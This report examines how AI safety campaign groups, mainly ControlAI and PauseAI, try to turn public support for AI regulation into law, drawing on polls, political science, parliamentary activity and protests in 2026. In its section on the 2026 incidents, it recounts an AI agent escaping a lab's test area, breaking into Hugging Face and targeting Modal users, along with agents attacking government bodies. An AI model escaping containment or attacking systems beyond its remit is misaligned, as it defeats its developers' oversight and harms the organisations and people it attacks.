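# How AI safety advocacy groups try to turn public support into law without a crisis

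## Why does broad public support for AI regulation not become law by itself?

AI safety advocacy groups are organisations that campaign for laws to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Some concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities across the board. Four groups active in Britain or the United States take different routes:

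- ControlAI, a non-profit organisation in London, asks lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and to prohibit its development.
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has since spread to Britain, the United States and elsewhere, asks governments for a treaty that would halt the training of more powerful AI until developers can show that it is safe.
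- Encode, an American organisation that grew out of a student campaign, asks state legislatures and Congress for safety duties on AI developers and protections for young users.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, asks Congress for federal safeguards on AI and resists broad pre-emption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

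Each of the four groups has a theory of change, an account of how its activity is supposed to produce the result it wants. All four start from the observation that most people already agree that AI needs more regulation. That agreement has so far produced little law on the most advanced systems. Breese (2026) noted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence by October 2026.

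### Polls on support

In the newest large American survey, from October 2026, 76% of respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans, and even among people who use AI every day it was 73%. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, reports the results, which come from 2,980 members of a nationally representative panel. A climate journalism centre at the University of Southern California ran the poll for a podcast.

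Other pollsters, including some with opposed political leanings, worded the question differently and got similar answers, so slanted wording is unlikely to explain the results. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). Rasmussen Reports, a firm whose work conservatives often cite, found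 that nearly two-thirds of voters favoured government regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). Most voters also told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

In Britain the figures on specific rules are older, and the most striking come from a campaign group, ControlAI. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a survey run with the polling company YouGov, in which 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", 71% supported a licensing regime, and 74% supported giving regulatory powers to the government's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% said public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from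 emerging, in an October 2023 YouGov survey commissioned by the group. YouGov samples independently of its clients, but they have a say in the questions. The phrase "quick development" encourages agreement, and neither result shows how people would weigh a ban against its drawbacks. Because the two surveys asked different questions, the difference between 60% and 73% doesn't show a trend.

Polls conducted without campaigners' involvement show similar results, though they provide less evidence about support for particular laws. NatCen, the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that support for AI regulation was broadly similar across the political spectrum. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, described the public as worried about AI and wanting control over it. In the same month, YouGov found that 75% of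 1,287 adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of AI, based on about 2,000 interviews from April. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reported that the same research showed strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining.

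Majority support for "more regulation" also doesn't mean majority support for any particular bill. When Navigator Research asked Americans for their two main worries about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity. Thirty-five percent chose job losses and economic trouble, and the same share chose social harms such as fake content. A legislator could address most of these people's worries with a law on scams or deepfakes, without regulating frontier AI.

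### Measures of salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from the opinion they give when asked about it. The strictest American measure is Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series (2026), which uses an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Computers and technology, the nearest category to AI, drew 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026.

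Navigator Research asks people to pick from a list the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue on the list that year. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but 61% picked rising prices, 44% the economy and employment, and 41% healthcare.

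The two series are compatible because Gallup's question measures what people think of first, while Navigator's measures what they will add when reminded. AI seems to have become a common secondary concern in America while remaining almost nobody's main one. The Navigator figure rose by four points in the eight months to August and by ten in the next two. Support for regulation rose by only six points over the whole period, which suggests that people who already wanted rules began to care more about getting them.

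Public support for AI regulation probably doesn't change how people vote. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to switch parties over it. Rasmussen Reports, however, found a significant advantage for Democrats, so voters may be starting to see a difference between the parties.

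British polls show that few people name AI as an important national issue, but they do not settle whether that share has risen. The pollster Ipsos telephones about a thousand adults each month and asks for the most important issue facing the country, then for other important ones. In early July 2026, AI was not among the top eleven answers, which ranged from immigration at 43% to crime at 11%, according to Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026). Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) shows inflation and immigration tied at 37% in November, with AI still outside the top five, the lowest of which stood at 17%. The Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,520 adults that autumn and let them choose as many issues as they liked. ONS (2026) reported that 90% chose the cost of living and 79% the health service. Its bulletin included issues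 chosen by as few as 10%, such as industrial action, but did not list AI.

A rise from, say, 2% to 8% would not show up in any of those rankings. General unease did grow. Ipsos (2026) found in September that 62% of Britons feared technological progress was "destroying our lives", up seven points from 2025 and the highest figure since the question was first asked in 1997.

### From opinion to law

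The political scientist V. O. Key explained in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) why politicians sometimes respond to views that nobody is pressing on them. Key called these views latent opinion. People hold them without acting on them, so politicians have to guess how people would react if an opponent or an event stirred them to act. On this account, a poll matters to a legislator because it helps predict how people will vote. If 76% of voters want more regulation but the legislator expects nobody to raise the issue at the next election, the legislator has no reason to fear losing votes over it.

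R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) sets out the conditions under which voters can punish a legislator. They must notice an effect, trace it to something the government did, and connect that action to their own representative. Usually somebody has to draw the connection for them. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions poorly, because the harm that safety groups fear most lies in the future, and a bill that never comes to a vote leaves no voting record for which to punish legislators.

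Businesses often follow regulation closely even when most voters do not. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set the rules on hostile takeovers. Few voters cared about the subject, and organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in government. Culpepper argued that managers had the resources to lobby on technical detail year after year, while politicians and journalists who knew little about the subject deferred to their expertise. By contrast, voters were angry about executive pay, so politicians had something to gain by defying business, and managers' expertise counted for less.

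AI companies have the same advantages, perhaps to a greater degree, since much of what anyone knows about an unreleased model comes from its developer. But unlike the managers Culpepper studied, who mostly wanted the same thing, AI executives do not all oppose rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for "robust safeguards" and a regulatory regime under American leadership, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Companies that accept regulation in principle can still use quiet negotiations to decide what it contains.

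Disasters often draw attention to an issue that had received little. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events: sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. "Crisis" is the everyday word for such an event when it pushes an issue up the political agenda. The standard example is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Birkland also found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance laws on prevention, because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready.

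Together, these arguments lead a sceptic of campaigning to conclude that AI regulation will not become law without a crisis. On this view, public support stays latent and firms with expertise shape whatever rules there are, until a disaster makes the subject too prominent to leave to them. Campaigners can prepare bills for that moment but cannot make it come sooner.

Campaigners reply that somebody can rouse latent opinion, or represent it to lawmakers, before any disaster. PauseAI's protests and the American groups' election work try to rouse it. ControlAI's briefings come closer to representing it, because they tell lawmakers what their constituents already think and ask them to act on it. Key's theory leaves room for both approaches, since a politician who expects voters to start caring about an issue may act early. Low salience can even help, because a lawmaker who takes up a cause that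 gets little attention upsets few voters. Birkland also did not hold that disasters are the only way onto the agenda. The sceptic's rule therefore goes further than the scholarship behind it. A single binding law on frontier AI that campaigners got passed without a crisis would refute the rule, though friendly statements from politicians would not be enough.

### The incidents of 2026

Calm conditions became harder to find in the middle of 2026. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) had broken into its systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. About a week later, in the week of 20 July, OpenAI revealed that it had been testing the agent and that the agent had escaped from a secure area. Ahmed wrote that the agent was reportedly outside its test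 area for a week before OpenAI realised, and that it had also tried to compromise users of Modal, another technology firm.

The attack drew less attention than its description might suggest. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find reports of it. Berger has an interest in the subject getting more coverage, but the Navigator figure of 11% in August does not suggest that the public was alarmed either.

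Reports of attacks on governments followed in September and October. Breese described agents from American frontier laboratories acting unpredictably and conducting cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *The New York Times* reported the American case on 25 September. On 1 October, Reuters, citing a research firm, reported an attempt to hack a Canadian government website. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, was attacked in November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham said that, while investigations continued, the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. The link to AI is weaker here than in the earlier cases, and this may be a different kind of event, since criminals who use AI as a tool pose a different problem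 from an agent that escapes its developer.

None of these accounts reports a death or damage on the scale of a major oil spill, so 2026 had no AI crisis if a crisis means a catastrophe. It may have had one under Birkland's definition, which can include events that reveal the possibility of greater harm, as when an agent leaves its test area and attacks a company. The attacks on government bodies also gave politicians a direct stake in the issue.

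The jump in the Navigator series after August could be due to the incidents, but it could also be due to the public warnings about AI and the American midterm campaign in the same weeks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, which Breese credited with bringing superintelligence to wide public notice. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September after a week of public warnings. Campaigners were also using the incidents in their own appeals.

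For these reasons, this report counts a law, vote or public commitment as won without a crisis if it came before the Hugging Face disclosure in mid-July 2026. Such wins count even though AI was already doing slow harm, for example to mental health, which may explain some laws to protect children. Anything later is a mixed case, and the relevant evidence is whether the proposal already existed in July, who was pushing it, and what reasons the decision-makers gave.

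Britain was a mixed case that autumn. In early October, after the reports from Australia, the United States and Canada, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", in words Breese quoted. On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he based that warning on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories, and cited the attack on the benefits department as a reason to strengthen defences at home. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services and data centres but does not limit the development of frontier AI.

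## Has ControlAI's briefing of lawmakers brought Britain closer to a law on superintelligence?

ControlAI has persuaded an MP to introduce a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain, and by May 2026 about 46 MPs had signed its campaign statement. The government opposes the bill, so it is very unlikely to pass. Ministers changed their tone on AI in autumn 2026, but they attributed the change to cyberattacks and expert warnings rather than to the campaign.

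### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's strategy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a public position on those policies. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a prohibition on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research.

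ControlAI's plan assumes that lawmakers have not acted because nobody has told them about the danger. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Andrea Miotti, the group's chief executive, writes with Amadori and Alfour that its staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that in most cases nobody had explained the risk of extinction to the lawmaker before. The three argue that governments take their positions from the people around them, including colleagues, legislators, the media and voters, and would accept the drawbacks of an international ban only if many of these groups pressed for it at once.

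They also think the pressure must be about extinction specifically, because vague unease about AI would lead to half-measures. ControlAI therefore doesn't campaign on other AI risks. By this reasoning, polls showing that people worry about scams or jobs are of limited use to the group, even when they also say they want more regulation.

Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30%. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough to reach every member within three to six months. It would also pay for a campaign the size of the British one in every other G7 country, and for about two billion ad views.

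They think the money would go so far mainly because almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign against extinction should face few committed opponents. American campaigns on divisive subjects such as abortion can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They add that the work does not require rare talent, because a new graduate can try to raise a number such as signatures per briefing.

The percentages are the campaigners' own guesses. The argument about opponents is weak because people can oppose a ban without wanting anyone to die. They may doubt that superintelligence would cause extinction, or believe that its developers could control it. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, which gives companies and governments a reason to resist.

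### From cold email to signature

ControlAI began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff brief those who agree to meet and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly about superintelligence, and finally to act in Parliament by securing debates or proposing legislation.

The fullest figures come from an assessment that lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, co-wrote in May 2026. By 5 May, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when briefed, 48.5% went on to sign, up from just over a third in the first three months.

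The 48.5% rate probably overstates how persuasive the briefings would be across Parliament, since politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than forty signatories may have joined without a briefing changing their minds. Fewer lawmakers go on to make public declarations about extinction or superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues counted 21 such declarations by British lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed.

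A majority in the Commons takes 326 votes, about seven times the number of MPs who had signed. At the pace of the first sixteen months, ControlAI would need roughly eight more years to sign up 326 MPs. But a campaign can succeed with far fewer signatures if it wins over the government, which normally has a majority.

Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a prohibition, so signing it is also not a promise to vote for a ban. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models. A Labour MP could therefore sign without asking for anything beyond party policy, although the statement's reference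 to extinction was unusual in British politics.

Ordinary voters have played a small part. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. According to lgonza, the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at most 8% of all the signatures, and at least a thousand emails per signature. Andrea (2026), Miotti's summary of ControlAI's results, gives a total of more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States, so most of them probably went to American lawmakers.

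In Britain, ControlAI relies mostly on warning politicians directly about extinction, and pressure from the public has added little. This approach has worked for collecting signatures, but it is less likely to make an MP defy party managers, because few voters would notice if the MP signed and then did nothing more. The advertising in the $50 million budget could make more voters notice.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

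The assessment compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors disclose a conflict of interest. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, the two organisations work together, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The authors also chose the comparison campaigns and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

| Campaign | What supporters endorsed | Support | Time |
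|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
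| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net zero policies | About 50 parliamentarians | 3 years |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | A pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months |

ControlAI's high ranking depends partly on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, it gained about 35 signatures a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge and about 118 for the Big Ask. ControlAI had a much smaller staff than Friends of the Earth and a much less familiar subject, so the claim that it used its resources efficiently is stronger than the claim that it gained signatures quickly.

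The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, is the most useful comparison because it ended in an Act of Parliament. It began in May 2005, when no country had a binding national climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, over 100 organisations joined a supporting coalition, and 64% of MPs signed a parliamentary motion, though signing one commits an MP to little. The Labour government announced a bill after 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, had also called for a bill in 2006, so Labour had a competitor on the issue. ControlAI asks for something similarly new, but it has neither that level of public involvement nor a major party leader competing with the government to offer a ban.

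ControlAI also has far less contact with ministers than AI companies do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. These figures fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which businesses lobby most effectively out of public view. But they don't prove that the industry got its way, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI deliberately concentrates on backbenchers.

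### From debates to a bill

The campaign's first results in Parliament came in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened another on an international moratorium. The official record on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that both peers thanked ControlAI, Fairfax for help with his speech. Both debates were Questions for Short Debate, in which peers speak and a minister replies but nobody votes.

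On 3 February Baroness Berger, who is on ControlAI's list of supporters, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to the record of the exchange on Parallel Parliament. ControlAI can fairly claim that it helped bring the subject before Parliament months before the Hugging Face attack, but none of these occasions required a decision.

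In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* noted that passing the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

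The bill appears to have left the Commons without the amendment. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in July, Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. Peers were examining the bill in detail in September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced a government amendment about whether the bill should cover government services. It did not address shutting down AI.

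Sobel's next proposal went much further. By May, ControlAI had published a draft ban, which it wrote with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). On 8 September, Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a bill from an MP who is not a minister. UK Parliament (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbencher a short speech to make the case for a new law.

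ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state rather than by its intelligence. The term covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly helped develop such a system could face life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

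The draft also restricts what it calls precursors to superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on their own. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it. Letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each main stage in advance would itself be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

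These provisions could affect work that AI companies already do. In a letter in November, the AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister that companies were using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the letter. Whether a British laboratory broke the law would depend on how closely its staff supervised that work. The broad definition makes the ban harder to evade but also gives companies a strong reason to fight it.

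On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said the bill was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The letter had fewer signatories than the campaign statement, which 93 parliamentarians at Westminster had signed by May. Some may not have had time to sign the letter, but the gap may also mean that support for a ban is narrower than support for regulation.

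Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually come late in the day's business, and if MPs run out of time, a single objection can stop a bill from going further. It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill that day.

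### The campaign or the incidents?

ControlAI had drafted the ban before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the incidents did not prompt the proposal, but they did give Sobel a new argument for it. In the *PoliticsHome* article, Sobel opened with the attack, then announced the bill and ended by saying that "this is an early warning shot". Sobel also cited more than 125 supporters, about the same number as in May, so there is little sign that many new supporters signed up that summer.

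The government's first concrete response was to announce a team to deal with AI agents that act beyond their operators' intentions. Rough described this as a reaction to events such as the Hugging Face attack. The government remained undecided about legislation. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a Commons committee that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration (Narayan 2026).

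That committee opened an inquiry in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) gave three reasons: testimony from whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model, and called for new legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

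The report's summary doesn't mention ControlAI, but it does mention AI agents that escaped from tests and entered government systems. Only one of the committee's eleven members, Chris Bloore, appears on ControlAI's list of signatories. The proposed power to halt a model resembles Sobel's March amendment, and the campaign may have made the idea more familiar. But MPs who had just heard about escaped agents could easily have thought of it themselves.

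Burnham's statement on 30 November, which drew on talks with the AI Security Institute and AI companies, is stronger evidence for the influence of the incidents and expert advice than for ControlAI's. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told senior MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He mentioned "lots of comment from various quarters" but did not name ControlAI.

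A prime minister might not mention a campaign group even if it had influenced the decision. ControlAI's theory also predicts that its influence will often be indirect, reaching ministers through colleagues and the media. The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and that same month he promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. The timing does not show that the letter caused the promise, and Burnham's policy differs from what ControlAI wants. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called for human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, but did not propose to ban superintelligence.

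### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the early steps of its British campaign abroad with even fewer staff. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, according to Miotti and colleagues. The Canadian Parliament later held hearings at which ControlAI staff and other experts testified about extinction. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, and by March 2026 it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers across Canada and Germany, as Andrea reported. In the United States, its staff had met 18 members of Congress and people from more than 90 congressional offices by May. Lawmakers in all three countries have taken the meetings, but none of the countries has banned superintelligence.

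The United States does have a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

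The evidence that ControlAI influenced this bill is thin. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the British and American bills as parts of one trend. Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI was working with legislators abroad on similar bans and also mentioned Sanders's plans, but did not say that the group had helped with them. ControlAI's meetings in Congress may have had some influence, but so may the summer's incidents, and Sanders and Casar could have reached the idea without ControlAI.

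The American bill faces opposition similar to that in Britain. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that AI systems already in use have traits the bill would prohibit. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to advance because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured faster AI development.

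## Do PauseAI's protests turn agreement into political pressure?

PauseAI's protests grew from two people in London in 2023 to about 1,000 at a rally in November 2026, but they have not led to any law. The clearest sign of their influence was a letter British politicians signed in 2025, which concerned a company's promise rather than legislation. ControlAI mostly persuades lawmakers in private, while PauseAI tries to show them that voters care enough to act.

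### PauseAI's theory of change

The worldwide halt that PauseAI wants would last until frontier AI development is under democratic control as well as safe. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from the view that experts and the public already agree. The group cites a figure of 86% of AI researchers who consider the problem of controlling AI real and important. It blames the lack of a pause on three other obstacles:

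- Companies and countries gain so much from being first that politicians who understand the risks may still refuse to slow down their own country.
- People underestimate how fast AI is improving.
- People find it hard to take in, emotionally, how bad the outcome could be.

PauseAI thinks a pause must be international because of the race. It proposes a treaty that a few countries would start and others would join, like the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC comparison is optimistic, since manufacturers could sell substitutes, while AI companies have no substitute for frontier AI. The other route to a pause is through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced models, TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML, so a halt at any one of these companies would halt the industry.

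PauseAI intends its protests to raise awareness and recruit members, and it expects even small ones to get press coverage because the subject is new. Local groups keep the new members active. Volunteers then email and meet their representatives, who PauseAI believes lack both information and an emotional grasp of the danger. These activities address the second and third obstacles more directly than the first, because a protest in London does little to change the incentives of the US or Chinese government.

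The British chapter has a somewhat different theory, which it describes in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review from the first half of 2026. It expects progress in AI to persuade the public more than its own messages will. It reasons that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry, so each advance worries more of them. The chapter sees its job as giving those people something to do.

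It describes two ways this could succeed. In one, 10,000 volunteers, or about 15 for each MP, lobby as persistently as the American sugar industry, whose supporters flood politicians with calls when a bill threatens them. In the other, a million people march in Westminster after an AI catastrophe that is "significant, but not existential", and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause. Even the lobbying version includes daily protests outside Downing Street after a "warning shot". PauseAI UK is therefore preparing for a crisis, as Birkland's earthquake specialists did, while also trying to win without one.

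### The letter about Google

At the end of June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the company's safety promises. The protest drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In August the group published an open letter in which 63 British politicians accused the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. *TIME* reported that Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release.

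A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists both the letter and the early access in the chapter's record. The letter may well have helped, because it embarrassed a named company over a promise that was easy to keep. But the evidence for this is the order of events, and the *TIME* article or the institute's own requests could have had the same effect. Google made the change well before the incidents of 2026, so it didn't take a crisis, though Google could reverse it at any time.

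In December 2025, several signatories spoke in a debate in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Such debates don't decide policy. The chapter has since worked on two modest proposals. One is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. The other would make developers liable for harm that their systems cause, which the chapter considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. All of this work cost about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026 the chapter had no secure funding beyond June.

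### Turnout before and after the incidents

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups marched past the offices of AI companies in King's Cross, London. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. The turnout was small for a London march but several times that of the previous summer.

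Not all of the marchers wanted a pause. Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on harms AI is already causing, brought roughly as many people as PauseAI, which suggests that PauseAI brought closer to 150. Transformer found that some marchers were worried about data centres' use of water, the livelihoods of illustrators and the power of large companies.

Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The group protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked that protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, told Foot that "suddenly last week it has all completely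 changed", and cited the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic.

Miller's account fits the chapter's theory that events create concern, which campaigners then gather. It also means the surge is poor evidence that three years of protests had changed many minds. The government credited insiders too in its first response. On the day of the protest, Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, said ministers should "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI.

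Far fewer people protested than signed up. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, its largest turnout yet. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at most one protester for every 20 sign-ups. In San Francisco, about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Other American campaigners protested nationwide in October, asking Congress for regulation and a freeze on AI development. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered the rally at OpenAI's headquarters.

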